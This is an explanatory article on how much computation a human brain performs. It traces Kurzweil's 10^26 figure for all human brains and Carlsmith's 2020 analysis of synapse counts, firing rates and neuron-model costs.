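# How much computation human brains perform, singly and in total: the 10^26 estimate

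## Where the figure of 10^26 comes from and what it measures

An estimate of the brain's computing power gives a speed, in operations per second, at which a computer could do what a human brain does. Multiplying it by the number of people alive gives a total for the species, and one such total is 10^26 operations per second. That figure comes from Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and technology writer, who spoke in July 2002 at a small meeting run by Edge, an online forum for scientists and writers. Edge's *Rebooting Civilization II* lists the other participants as the physicists Seth Lloyd, Paul Steinhardt and Alan Guth and the computer scientist Marvin Minsky.

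In his Edge talk *The Intelligent Universe*, Kurzweil said that human civilization's biological brains perform 10^26 calculations per second. He allowed that people could argue about the figure but called it "for all practical purposes, fixed". Including animals might raise the total a little, he said, though he did not know by how much. Computing machines were then millions of times behind, but he said they would draw level in the 2020s and dominate afterwards, "at least from a hardware perspective". In *The Singularity*, another Edge talk from about the same time, he repeated the 10^26 figure, put the crossover at around 2030, and added that the biological total would still be of the same order of magnitude fifty years later.

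"Fixed" here means that the brain's capacity grows very slowly compared with that of computers. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) notes that the most advanced mammals have added about one cubic inch of brain every hundred thousand years, while computers roughly double in capacity every year.

### The product and its purpose

The arithmetic behind the figure is a single multiplication, which Kurzweil writes out in the appendix to the 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*:

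10^16 calculations per second per brain × 10^10 brains = 10^26 calculations per second

Ten billion brains is a round number, well above the population of the time. The 10^16 is Kurzweil's estimate of what a "functional simulation of all brain regions" would need. The same appendix gives a much larger estimate, about 10^19, for a simulation that reproduces the important nonlinear behavior of every neuron and every connection. Multiplying that by ten billion would have given a human total of 10^29. The thousandfold difference depends entirely on what the simulation has to reproduce. In an earlier essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) multiplied neurons by connections by calculations per connection and got 2 × 10^16 for a brain and 2 × 10^26 for the human race, which match the later figures when rounded to the nearest power of ten.

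Forecasters wanted such a number so they could estimate when computers would match the brain. They plot the computing power that $1,000 buys, extend the curve, and find the year in which it reaches the level of one brain. Kurzweil's curve reached one brain for $1,000 around 2023 and the whole human race for $1,000 around 2049. He also uses the human total to date the Singularity, the point at which he expects technological change to become so fast that it ruptures human history. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs his argument. In the early 2030s, the world would manufacture each year at least as much new computing capacity as all living human brains have. Kurzweil places the Singularity in the mid-2040s, when a year's production would be a billion times the human total. AI Impacts objects that this compares one year's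 output of machines with the existing stock of brains, though the slip is minor if hardware lasts only a few years. More seriously, the group sees no clear reason why the Singularity should come when annual production is a billion times the human total rather than when it first equals that total, a decade earlier.

Kurzweil argued that even an error of several orders of magnitude in the brain estimate would move his dates by a relatively small number of years. That follows from his assumptions. If computing power per dollar doubles every year, a tenfold error shifts the dates by a little over three years and a thousandfold error by about ten. But the argument applies only to the dates, and only if computing power grows as he assumed. It gives no evidence about how much computation human brains perform.

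The most thorough examination of the per-brain number is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Carlsmith wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now named Coefficient Giving, after consulting more than 30 experts. It was meant to inform an investigation by a colleague there, Ajeya Cotra, into when it would become feasible to train various kinds of AI systems, because the computation needed to train a system depends partly on the computation needed to run it.

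### Neurons, synapses and spikes

The human brain contains around 100 billion neurons, cells specialized for sending and receiving signals, and roughly as many other cells. A typical neuron has a cell body, branching extensions (the dendrites) that receive signals, and one long fiber (the axon) that carries signals away. The far end of the axon splits into many branches, and each branch meets another cell, usually at a dendrite, across a very thin gap. This junction is called a synapse, and Carlsmith estimates that a brain has 10^14 to 10^15 of them.

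Pumps in a neuron's membrane keep ion concentrations different inside and outside the cell, which produces a voltage across the membrane. When the voltage reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions flow in, and the voltage jumps briefly. This jump, called a spike, runs down the axon to its terminals, where it lets in calcium, which can trigger the release of chemicals called neurotransmitters. These drift across the gap to the next neuron and bind to receptors, which directly or indirectly open channels that push that neuron's voltage toward or away from its threshold.

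Modelers usually reduce all this to a few quantities. A synaptic event is the arrival of one spike at one synapse. The synaptic weight is a number for the expected size and direction of the event's effect on the receiving neuron. It changes with the past activity of both neurons, and these changes are a large part of learning. The firing rate is the average number of spikes a neuron sends per second, in hertz. Brains also signal in other ways, such as through chemicals that diffuse over groups of cells and through direct electrical junctions, but most estimates begin with spikes and synapses.

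### Operations, rates and totals

An operation is a step from inputs to an output that someone has chosen to treat as basic. For computers, the usual choice is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that the machine stores in a form like scientific notation. Speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). In 2020, a V100, a graphics processor that cost about $10,000, performed up to about 10^14 FLOP/s, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku about 4 × 10^17.

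FLOP/s is a rate, but it is easy to confuse with a total, especially because 10^26 also appears in AI regulation as a total. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for instance, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counted over the entire training run, however long it takes. A computing cluster working at 10^19 operations per second would reach that total in just under four months. One brain, at Kurzweil's figure of 10^16 per second, would need more than 300 years, and all of humanity, at his figure of 10^26 per second, would need one second. The two uses of the number are unrelated. Training a system can also take far more computation than running it. Carlsmith cites an image classifier, ResNet-152, that took about 10^19 FLOP to train and uses about 10^10 to classify one picture.

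The brain has no built-in operation count, unlike a V100, which engineers designed to perform FLOPs, so anyone estimating the brain's computation must choose what to count. Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, suggested synapse operations as one alternative to millions of instructions per second and megaflops, neither of which seemed to him quite appropriate for a brain. That choice is reasonable, but counting ion channel openings and closings would give a much larger number, because they happen far more often than spikes reach synapses. As Carlsmith puts it, "You can't just pick a thing to count, and count it." One also needs to know how many FLOPs it takes to reproduce each event, and to have some reason to believe that a model made of such events would do what the brain does. The number of FLOPs per event can be more or less than one. A person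 who multiplies two large numbers mentally, for example, uses a great many spikes to do what a computer does in one FLOP.

The same problem arises with computer chips. Carlsmith asks how many FLOP/s it would take to play the video game Donkey Kong "the way" the MOS 6502, a simple microprocessor, does. The count depends on whether one must reproduce each transistor or only the logic gates, and on whether one may replace the circuits that add numbers with different ones. This ambiguity remains even though engineers know every transistor in the chip. Simulating every transistor in a V100 would take far more than the 10^14 FLOP/s that the V100 delivers, so the finest level of detail is a poor guide to capacity. Modeling a brain part by part may lead to the same overestimate.

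The roboticist Hans Moravec, who made forecasts like Kurzweil's, acknowledged on Edge that his own figure for the brain depends on the level of detail emulated. It assumes an emulation at the scale of the eye's edge detectors, where a few hundred thousand calculations per second do the job of a few hundred neurons. He said that representing each neuron explicitly would raise the requirement, "maybe a lot".

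Moreover, we lack an engineer's knowledge of which details a model of a brain can leave out. This was true even of the roundworm *C. elegans* when Carlsmith wrote in 2020. Biologists had had a map of the connections between its 302 neurons since 1986, but no one had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of conditions.

### What "equivalent to the brain" could mean

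Carlsmith avoids the problem by asking an easier question, which he explains with an analogy. Suppose you want to build a bridge across a river and wonder whether you have enough bricks. If an old bridge nearby is made of 100,000 bricks, you know that 100,000 are enough. You don't know the minimum, because you have studied only one bridge and haven't worked out the limits of efficient bridge-building. If the old bridge is made of steel, you might still work out how many bricks would do the work of that much steel. But if someone asks how many bricks are "equivalent" to the steel bridge, you can't answer until they say what they want to know.

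The brain is the steel bridge. When people speak of the FLOP/s equivalent to it, Carlsmith finds, they may mean any of four things.

The simplest meaning is the smallest number of FLOP/s that would be enough to perform the brain's tasks by any method. A task here is defined by its inputs and outputs, such as reading a description of a hard software problem and producing working code within an hour, so it doesn't matter whether the machine is conscious. This meaning is clear enough, but studying brains gives only indirect evidence about the number, because the most efficient method may look nothing like a brain. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher whom Carlsmith consulted, thought the brain might be only modestly less efficient than that method, since he expected it to perform at least some tasks in a nearly optimal way while using most of its resources, but Carlsmith did not investigate this.

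A second meaning also requires the machine to work in a brain-like way, so someone has to specify how similar it must be. For example, a program could divide the work between two hemispheres as the brain does, but do everything within each hemisphere using shortcuts the brain doesn't use. It would resemble a brain only in that division, and there is no obvious principle for deciding whether that is enough.

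One can also consider only the systems that a particular process could find, such as the first systems with human abilities that people will build. This version is the most useful for predicting AI, but it is also the hardest to estimate because it depends on everything that affects how research and training will go.

The last group consists of looser analogies with computers, such as counting the brain's "operations per second" or the additions and multiplications its biophysics literally carries out. Carlsmith sees more promise in finding the fewest FLOP/s that would cover any useful task an arbitrarily skilled programmer could get the machine to do. For a V100, this method correctly gives 10^14. To apply it to a brain, one must first decide whether programming a brain means teaching it through talk and books or adjusting its chemistry directly.

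Carlsmith thinks it isn't entirely clear which of these Kurzweil and Moravec had in mind, though there is some support for the first. On any careful reading, however, the per-brain estimate of 10^16 operations per second is said to be *enough* for one brain. If it is, then 10^26 is enough for ten billion brains working at once. That could be far more than necessary. If so, "human civilization has 10^26 calculations per second" overstates what its brains could contribute, measured by the work they do.

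A fast enough machine would also need enough memory to store its information and enough bandwidth to move it into place in time. Eugene Izhikevich, who ran a large brain simulation, lacked the memory for all the synaptic weights, some 10,000 terabytes, and had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step. Carlsmith assumes adequate memory and bandwidth in his estimates. He also assumes the right software, including whatever a system acquires through training, and warns that creating it may be extremely hard. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil also called hardware capacity necessary but not sufficient for human levels of ability, and he expected the software to come from studying the brain itself.

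Carlsmith sorts the evidence about a single brain into four kinds. Researchers can count the brain's parts and estimate the arithmetic needed to model what they do. They can find an artificial system that does the same task as some region, such as the retina, and scale up the computation it uses to the whole brain. They can calculate how many operations physics would allow with the brain's energy supply. Or they can estimate how much information the brain moves, and infer its computing speed from the ratio between communication and computation in machines.

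## Estimates from counting synapses and nerve impulses

Most people who have estimated the brain's computing power started by counting synaptic events, the arrivals of spikes at synapses. The usual calculation has three inputs:

operations per second = synapses × average firing rate × operations per synaptic event

A synapse receives a spike each time the neuron on its sending side fires, so multiplying the number of synapses by the average firing rate gives the number of synaptic events per second. If a brain has 10^14 synapses and its neurons fire once per second on average, 10^14 events happen every second. A computer that could reproduce the effect of each event with a single addition would need 10^14 FLOP/s to reproduce these events. Carlsmith separately estimates the computation needed for learning and for how a neuron combines its inputs and fires. Those estimates depend on how complicated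 a model of the neuron has to be.

### Six decades of estimates

The mathematician John von Neumann made an early estimate of this kind in *The Computer and the Brain* (1958), though he counted neurons and ignored synapses. In the passage that Carlsmith quotes, von Neumann estimated that a sensory receptor accepts about 14 distinct impressions per second and treated each impression as one bit. He assumed 10^10 nerve cells, all working like receptors, which gives a total of about 10^11 bits per second.

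Merkle multiplied 10^15 synapses by about 10 impulses per second to get 10^16 synapse operations per second. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom assumed 10^11 neurons with 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second at each synapse, and 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10^17, which he gave as 10^17 operations per second.

Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) assumes fewer synapses and a higher rate. He gave each of 100 billion neurons a thousand connections, or 10^14 in total, and assumed that each connection performs 200 calculations per second. The result is 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, the "20 million billion" he also quoted in his Edge talk *The Singularity*. In 2005 he kept the 10^14 connections and explained that each takes about five milliseconds to reset, so it can act 200 times a second. He rounded the result to 10^16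 synaptic transactions per second, which is also his figure for a functional simulation of the brain. His figure for a detailed simulation is 10^19, which allows a thousand calculations for each transaction.

Two other estimates made this way differ by a factor of about a thousand. In 1996 Robert Freitas, who writes on nanotechnology, assumed only 10^10 neurons with a thousand synapses each, firing 10 times a second. He counted each event as one bit and divided by 64, because the largest supercomputers of the time worked on 64-bit words, to get about 10^12 operations per second. In 2017 the physicist Max Tegmark multiplied 10^11 neurons by 10^4 connections and one firing per second to get 10^15 FLOP/s.

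| Estimate | Synapses | Events per synapse per second | Operations per event | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle, 1989 | 10^15 | 10 | 1 | 10^16 |
| Freitas, 1996 | 10^13 | 10 | 1/64 | about 10^12 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 5 × 10^14 | 100 | 5 | about 10^17 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10^14 | 200 | 1 | 2 × 10^16 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^14 | 200 | 1 | about 10^16 |
| Kurzweil, 2005, detailed simulation | 10^14 | 200 | 1,000 | about 10^19 |
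| Tegmark, 2017 | 10^15 | 1 | 1 | 10^15 |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | 10^14–10^15 | 0.1–1 | 1–100 | 10^13–10^17 |

Merkle's and Kurzweil's estimates agree to within a factor of two, but only because their differences nearly cancel. Merkle assumes ten times as many synapses, and Kurzweil assumes they work twenty times as fast. Von Neumann's figure is about 140,000 times lower than Kurzweil's of 1999. He assumed a tenth as many neurons and a rate fourteen times lower, but most of the gap arises because he left out the thousand connections that Kurzweil gave each neuron.

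Carlsmith attributes the spread among the simple estimates, from about 10^12 to 10^17, mainly to synapse counts and firing rates. That is true of most of them, but the two extremes, Freitas and Bostrom, differ most in how many operations they count per event. Bostrom assumes 50 times as many synapses as Freitas and a firing rate ten times as high. He also counts each event as five operations, where Freitas counts it as 1/64 of one, a 320-fold difference that has nothing to do with biology. The other two inputs can be measured, at least in principle.

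### Neurons

For half a century, the accepted number of neurons in the human brain was 100 billion, according to *The Search for True Numbers of Neurons and Glial Cells* (von Bartheld, Bahney and Herculano-Houzel, 2016). The mathematician Alain Goriely, in *Eighty-six billion and counting* (2024), found no clear study behind the number.

In 2009 Frederico Azevedo and colleagues replaced it with a count. They used the isotropic fractionator, a technique that destroys the tissue to avoid the problem that neurons are packed much more densely in some places than in others. A researcher grinds preserved brain tissue in detergent, which dissolves the cells' outer membranes but leaves their nuclei whole, and then shakes the liquid to spread the nuclei evenly. The researcher stains the nuclei's DNA with a fluorescent dye and counts the nuclei in a few small samples under a microscope. *Cellular Composition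 of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, which applies the method to a much larger brain, used four samples with 60 to 300 nuclei apiece for each count. Multiplying the density of nuclei by the volume of liquid gives the number of cells. *Larger Fish Have Larger Brains With More Neurons* points out that this works only if all the cells end up in the liquid and each has exactly one nucleus. A second stain marks NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of most types of neuron, to show what share of the cells are neurons.

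Azevedo's group examined the brains of four men, aged 50 to 71, and found 86.1 billion neurons on average. BioNumbers, a database of biological measurements, lists a range of 78.8 to 95.4 billion, with about 69 billion of the neurons, or 80 percent, in the cerebellum. This structure at the back of the brain makes up only a tenth of the brain's mass.

Goriely accepted the data but disputed the conclusions people had drawn from them. Because only four brains were counted, the 95 percent confidence interval for the average runs from 73 to 99 billion neurons. The only other whole-brain count he could find came from Roberto Lent's group, which had used the same technique on five women aged 71 to 84. Their average was 67 billion, with an interval of 61 to 73 billion. The two intervals barely overlap, and Goriely did not think that age, sex or brain weight convincingly explained the difference.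 Among the five women, the second-lightest brain had the most neurons. He also noted that some types of neuron lack NeuN.

Lent (2025) replied in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defending the figure. He stressed how difficult it is to work with human brains after death, though he too recommended using such estimates with caution. Goriely seems right that nine brains cannot justify a figure as precise as 86 billion. But the disagreement matters little for an estimate of computing power, since the lowest and highest ends of the two intervals differ by a factor of only 1.6.

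### Synapses

Synapses are much harder to count because they are 200 to 500 nanometers across, so only an electron microscope can show them, and they begin to decay soon after death. Carlsmith found that most estimates fall between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses per neuron. Multiplying by 100 billion neurons gives the usual range of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses for the whole brain, which is wide almost entirely because estimates of the number per neuron vary.

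Part of the confusion is about what synapses "per neuron" means. If a source counts both the synapses a neuron makes and those it receives, multiplying by the number of neurons counts each synapse twice, once for each neuron it connects. *On human nanoscale synaptome* halves the product for this reason. If the source counts only the synapses a neuron receives, halving makes the total too low.

Counting the synapses in a known volume of tissue avoids this. Most such counts come from the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. In *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (2003), the neuroscientist Peter Lennie took densities of 700 million synapses and 40,000 neurons per cubic millimeter, or 17,500 synapses per neuron, from earlier work. He put the volume of the human cortex at 475,000 cubic millimeters, which at that density contains about 3.3 × 10^14 synapses.

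A much more detailed study of human cortex found a lower density of synapses. *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (2024), by Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues, describes a piece of temporal cortex that surgeons removed from a 45-year-old woman to reach the source of her epilepsy. The researchers cut it into 5,019 slices, each about 34 nanometers thick, imaged every slice with an electron microscope, and used software to trace the cells through the stack. The software detected 149.9 million synapses in the reconstructed volume of 1.05 cubic millimeters. The researchers checked a selection of axons by hand and found that the software had missed 11 percent of excitatory synapses (those that push the receiving neuron toward firing) and 35 percent of inhibitory ones, and that about 3 percent of its detections were false. Correcting for these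 errors gave a total of about 153 million.

That is roughly a fifth of the density Lennie used. But the tissue also had fewer neurons. Google Research's *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain* reports about 16,000, or 9,500 synapses per neuron, a little over half of Lennie's number. The estimate for the whole cortex therefore depends on how one scales up the sample. Scaling by volume gives 7 × 10^13 synapses, while multiplying 9,500 by the roughly 16 billion neurons in the cortex gives 1.5 × 10^14.

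Both results are near the bottom of the usual range. They are limited evidence because they come from one small piece of one person's brain. The tissue looked normal under a light microscope, but the researchers could not exclude subtle effects of long-term epilepsy or of the drugs used to treat it. Other work suggests somewhat higher numbers. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* describes a simulation built to match the real density of cortical tissue, with 43 billion synapses for 3.5 million neurons, or about 12,000 each.

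These figures leave out the cerebellum and everything else outside the cortex. Even with Lennie's higher density, the brain would need twice as many synapses outside the cortex as inside it to reach a total of 10^15. AI Impacts, cited by Carlsmith, estimates 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 for the whole brain. Kurzweil's 10^14 therefore looks closer than Merkle's 10^15, though Merkle's figure is still within the range neuroscientists commonly quote.

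### Firing rates

The older estimates differ most from current evidence in the firing rate they assume. In living animals, neurons usually fire at rates between 0.01 and 10 Hz, according to the recordings that Carlsmith reviewed, and the experts he consulted tended to assume an average of 1 to 10 Hz. Some neurons can fire hundreds of times per second in short bursts, but the 100 Hz that a reader of the older literature might take as typical is well above the usual range.

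Even the recorded firing rates are probably too high. Experimenters using an electrode find neurons by their spikes, so the average leaves out neurons that hardly ever fire. One estimate is that more than 90 percent of neurons in the cat's primary visual cortex belong to this "silent" group. AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* concludes that many published averages are about ten times too high as a result. The bias may be smaller in other parts of the brain, such as the cerebellum, whose large output neurons are active.

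Lennie calculated how many spikes the cortex's energy supply can support, without using electrodes. After each spike, the neuron that fired and the neurons it signals to use energy to pump ions back across their membranes. This energy comes from ATP, the molecule that carries energy inside cells. Lennie scaled up an energy budget for rat neurons to allow for the longer fibers and more numerous synapses of human neurons, and found that a single spike uses 2.4 billion ATP molecules. About half of these are used for the effects on receiving neurons and a third for carrying the spike along the axon.

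Brain scans show how much glucose the cortex consumes, which Lennie converted into a supply of 3.4 × 10^21 ATP molecules per minute. About half of this powers the pumps that move sodium and potassium across the membranes. Most of the pumping would go on even if no neuron ever fired, because cells have to maintain their resting voltage. After subtracting that, Lennie had 3.9 × 10^20 molecules per minute left for spikes. Restoring the sodium and potassium after one spike takes 2.2 × 10^9 molecules, and he assumed 1.9 × 10^10 neurons in the cortex:

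3.9 × 10^20 ÷ 60 seconds ÷ (2.2 × 10^9 × 1.9 × 10^10) ≈ 0.16 spikes per second per neuron

That is an average of one spike per neuron every six seconds. Individual neurons can fire rapidly, but very few can do so at once. If a strong signal is 10 spikes in 200 milliseconds, the cortex has enough energy for about one neuron in 312 to send one at any moment, and only if all the others are silent.

Lennie's own supplement gives some reason to doubt his view that no single source of error would change the 0.16 Hz estimate much. The energy for spikes is what remains after subtracting one large number from a slightly larger one, so a modest error in either has a big effect on the remainder. If the pumps use 40 percent of the cortex's energy instead of 50, the rate falls to 0.02 Hz. If they use 60 percent, it rises to 0.30 Hz. The highest published figure for glucose consumption gives 0.51 Hz. With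 9,500 synapses per neuron instead of 17,500, a spike would use less energy, and the rate the energy supply could sustain would rise by about a third, to roughly 0.2 Hz, if Lennie's other inputs stayed the same.

An average far above 1 Hz is much harder to defend. When Lennie chose values that all lowered the energy needed per spike or raised the energy available, he got 0.94 Hz. With his best estimates, an average of 1.8 Hz would make the cortex use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and 13 Hz would take more than the whole body uses. At 100 Hz, Bostrom's figure, the cortex would need 79 times its normal energy supply.

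The argument covers only the cortex, which has about a fifth of the brain's neurons, so applying it to the whole brain is an extrapolation. Activity also varies within the cortex. Glucose consumption in the visual cortex rises by about half when a person goes from darkness to a rich, flickering scene. Lennie calculated that this could support firing at about 0.8 Hz there, or up to 5 Hz if the neurons were already firing at 3 Hz in the dark. AI Impacts' best guess for the average is 0.1 to 2 Hz. Carlsmith, who gives most weight to the energy evidence, uses 0.1 to 1 Hz.

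### Operations per event, and how precise they must be

On the simplest estimate, a synaptic event needs one addition. A program adds the synaptic weight to a running total that represents the receiving neuron's voltage. Artificial neural networks use two operations per connection, a multiplication and an addition, because their units send graded values. A spike either arrives or doesn't, so it needs no multiplication.

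Carlsmith takes 100 FLOPs as a higher figure, mainly because a real spike's effect is spread over time. Channels in the receiving membrane open and close over some milliseconds, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOPs per event to reproduce this. Two of Carlsmith's experts thought a model could summarize the process with little computation or omit it. The rest of the 100 is a margin for whatever else might matter, such as the randomness of real synapses, which often release no neurotransmitter when a spike arrives. Carlsmith suspects that imitating this randomness would take little computation, but the neuroscientist Erik De Schutter told him it was an open question whether the brain uses it in more complicated ways.

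These operations don't have to be very precise. Standard floating-point numbers take 32 bits, but synapses appear to store far fewer. Thomas Bartol and colleagues estimated in 2015 that a synapse stores at least 4.7 bits, enough to distinguish about 26 strengths. Other estimates range from a quarter of a bit to 5 bits, and some experiments suggest that certain synapses have as few as two distinguishable strengths. Christof Koch estimated that a neuron's voltage has a useful resolution of 6 to 7 bits, because noise hides finer differences. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit operations would be adequate, so his figures are best compared with a chip's speed at 8 bits.

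Adding a 5-bit weight to a total takes one addition, so Bostrom's factor of five counts bits of precision as though they were operations.

### The sum with modern inputs

The human brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses. If each receives an average of 0.1 to 1 impulses per second, the total is 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events per second. At 1 to 100 FLOPs per event, this gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, the range Carlsmith considers plausible for this method. An average rate of 10 Hz would raise the upper end to 10^18 FLOP/s. Two of the four orders of magnitude in Carlsmith's range come from the number of operations per event, which no one has measured.

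Kurzweil's 10^16 lies inside this range partly by accident. His rate was too high by a factor of 200 or more, and the range includes his answer only because Carlsmith allows for more arithmetic per event. With Kurzweil's 10^14 connections and a rate of 0.1 to 1 Hz, one calculation per event gives only 10^13 to 10^14. Reaching 10^16 would take at least 100 calculations per event. Merkle's inputs, corrected in the same way, give 10^14 to 10^15.

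The brain doesn't have the energy to run all its connections together at Kurzweil's rate of 200 per second, which was the maximum for a single connection. Engineers also rate computers by their maximum speed, but a computer that does work only when a spike arrives can shift its effort to whichever synapses are active, so it needs to match only the total the brain can sustain. The maximum rate is easier to justify for a simulation that recalculates every synapse at every time step, whether or not a spike has arrived. With steps of one millisecond, such a simulation performs 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second.

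Carlsmith warns against taking comfort from the number of people who have arrived at something near 10^16. Nearly all of them assumed that synaptic events are the right thing to count and that each needs only a little arithmetic, so an error in that assumption would undermine all the estimates that rely on it. Some estimates also share sources. Merkle cited the textbook *Principles of Neural Science* for his inputs, and Carlsmith cites a later edition for his range of synapse counts. In one case the agreement comes from an arithmetic error. In 1990 the engineer Carver Mead multiplied 10^16 synapses by ten impulses per second and wrote down 10^16 instead of 10^17.

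Merkle tried a check based on energy use, without a synapse count or a firing rate. He calculated that moving a nerve impulse one millimeter along an insulated axon takes at least 5 × 10^-15 joules. If the brain can use 10 watts for this, its impulses can travel a combined 2 × 10^15 millimeters per second. To convert distance into synaptic events, he reasoned that a person recognizes an image in about a tenth of a second, enough time for a signal to cross at most 100 synapses while traveling about 100 millimeters. That is one synapse per millimeter, which gives 2 × 10^15 synaptic events per second.

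This was close to Merkle's 10^16, but he meant it as an upper bound, and it leaves out most of what Lennie later counted. Lennie's figures give only about 5 × 10^13 events per second in the cortex, which accounts for 44 percent of the brain's energy use. Merkle's check also treats the synaptic event as the unit of computation, so it cannot show whether one event should count as one operation or a thousand.

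## How the estimate changes with what a neuron is assumed to do

Counting synaptic events covers the signals that reach a neuron but leaves out how the neuron combines thousands of them and either fires or stays silent. On the simplest view, a computer could reproduce this step with 100 operations per second, but one research group needed about 20 billion per second. This difference changes the per-brain estimate far more than any dispute about synapse counts or firing rates.

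Carlsmith argues that what happens inside a cell can affect what the brain does only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model that correctly reproduces those signals can therefore ignore everything else in the cell. The remaining question is how much arithmetic it takes to compute a neuron's spikes from its inputs.

Updating the neurons can take as much computation as updating the synapses, even though synapses outnumber neurons by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. A model neuron usually recalculates its state at every time step, a thousand times a second or more, while a typical synapse receives a spike only once every one to ten seconds. The neurons' higher update rate roughly offsets their smaller number.

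### Neuron models and their cost

The simplest model is the unit used in most artificial neural networks. It adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero if it isn't. The output represents a firing rate rather than individual spikes, so recalculating it every 10 milliseconds may be enough.

An integrate-and-fire model tracks the neuron's voltage, which each input pushes up or down, and produces a spike and resets when the voltage reaches a threshold. In a 2004 comparison of neuron models, Eugene Izhikevich put this one at 5 to 13 operations per millisecond. He also pointed out that it can't reproduce some behavior of real neurons, such as the way many cortical neurons fire rapidly when a stimulus begins and then slow down. His own model adds a second equation, which lets it reproduce this and other patterns with 13 operations per millisecond.

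The Hodgkin–Huxley model is more detailed. Its equations describe how the channels for different ions open and close as the voltage changes. Izhikevich estimated that simulating a tenth of a millisecond with this model takes 120 operations.

All these models treat the neuron as a point with one voltage. A detailed compartmental model divides the dendrites into many short segments, each with its own voltage and channels, and solves thousands of equations to follow them. *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (Beniaguev, 2023) describes an attempt to replace one such model with an artificial neural network that gives the same output. The network was much faster than the compartmental model but still needed far more computation than a Hodgkin–Huxley model.

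| Model | What it includes | Operations per time step | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold unit | A sum of inputs, set to zero if negative | 1 per 10 ms | 100 | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich | Voltage and a second variable that lets firing patterns change | 13 per 1 ms | 1.3 × 10^4 | about 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | Voltage and several kinds of ion channel, at one point | 120 per 0.1 ms | 1.2 × 10^6 | about 10^17 |
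| Deep network of Beniaguev | The output of a neuron with full dendrites, without the mechanism | 2 × 10^7 per 1 ms | 2 × 10^10 | about 10^21 |
| Detailed compartmental model | Voltage and channels in every segment of the dendrites | perhaps 10^10 per 1 ms | perhaps 10^13 | perhaps 10^24 |

The compute estimates are Carlsmith's, and they span eleven orders of magnitude. If there are ten billion brains, as Kurzweil assumes, the human total would be between 10^23 and 10^34. Kurzweil's estimate of 10^16 per brain falls between the Izhikevich and Hodgkin–Huxley rows.

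The last row is the least reliable. Carlsmith got it by multiplying the deep network's computation requirement by about a thousand, because the network ran about 2,000 times faster than the detailed simulation it replaced. But as Beniaguev explains, part of that speedup came from running the network on graphics processors. The detailed model may therefore need fewer operations than Carlsmith's method implies.

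### Time steps and spikes

A simulation that updates every synapse every millisecond performs 1,000 to 10,000 times as many updates as one that updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. This raises a synapse-based estimate by the same factor, even if the model of each synapse is no more detailed. Updating every tenth of a millisecond would raise the estimate another tenfold.

If nothing important changes at a synapse between spikes, a program can skip it until the next spike without losing anything. Carlsmith assumes this for the simple models in which a synapse has a fixed weight. Much current hardware for neural networks performs unnecessary multiplications by zero, but he regards that as an engineering problem, and some newer chips are designed to avoid it. Some brain simulations already skip idle synapses. One, described in 2009 by a group that included IBM's Dharmendra Modha, updates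 neurons at every step but synapses only when a spike arrives.

A similar reduction may be possible for neurons. Paul Christiano suggested to Carlsmith that a program could collect a neuron's inputs over several steps and then compute the resulting spikes all at once. In his estimate, Rahul Sarpeshkar counts a millisecond of the Hodgkin–Huxley model, about 1,200 operations, only when a neuron fires. At 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, that comes to between 10^13 and 10^14 FLOP/s for the whole brain, at least a thousand times less than the table's figure for the same model.

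Nobody knows how short the steps have to be. Chris Eliasmith, whose simulated networks recognize digits and predict sequences of them, typically uses one millisecond. But a 1998 study found that, with standard methods of calculation, large networks of integrate-and-fire neurons need much shorter steps to synchronize correctly, in some conditions as short as a thousandth of a millisecond. Some real neurons, such as those in an owl's hearing system, respond to timing differences of less than a hundredth of a millisecond, though the owl's cells may be a rare case. If the whole brain needed such precision, every model in the table would require more computation.

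### How well the simple models predict real neurons

Simple models predict the spikes of more complicated models well. In 2005 Romain Brette and Wulfram Gerstner reported that an extended integrate-and-fire model predicted 96 percent of a detailed model's spikes to within two milliseconds. Real neurons are harder to predict. According to a 2012 review, simplified models predicted 60 to 82 percent of the predictable spikes in pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, and 60 to 100 percent in one type of inhibitory cell.

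Those tests involved an easier task than the one a neuron performs in a brain. The experimenters kept the cells alive outside the animal and injected current into the cell body, which bypasses whatever the dendrites do. Giving a neuron realistic input through its dendrites would be a better test, but no one knows what realistic input looks like because no one can record from all of a neuron's synapses at once in a living brain.

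Researchers also disagree about how accurate a prediction has to be. A model can mistime individual spikes without much harm if the brain mostly uses average firing rates, but even a small error could matter if the brain uses exact timing. Carlsmith guesses that rates are enough in many places but not everywhere. He also warns that a high prediction score may mean little, because someone could predict a good deal about human conversation from typical sounds, volumes and turn-taking without being able to produce a meaningful sentence.

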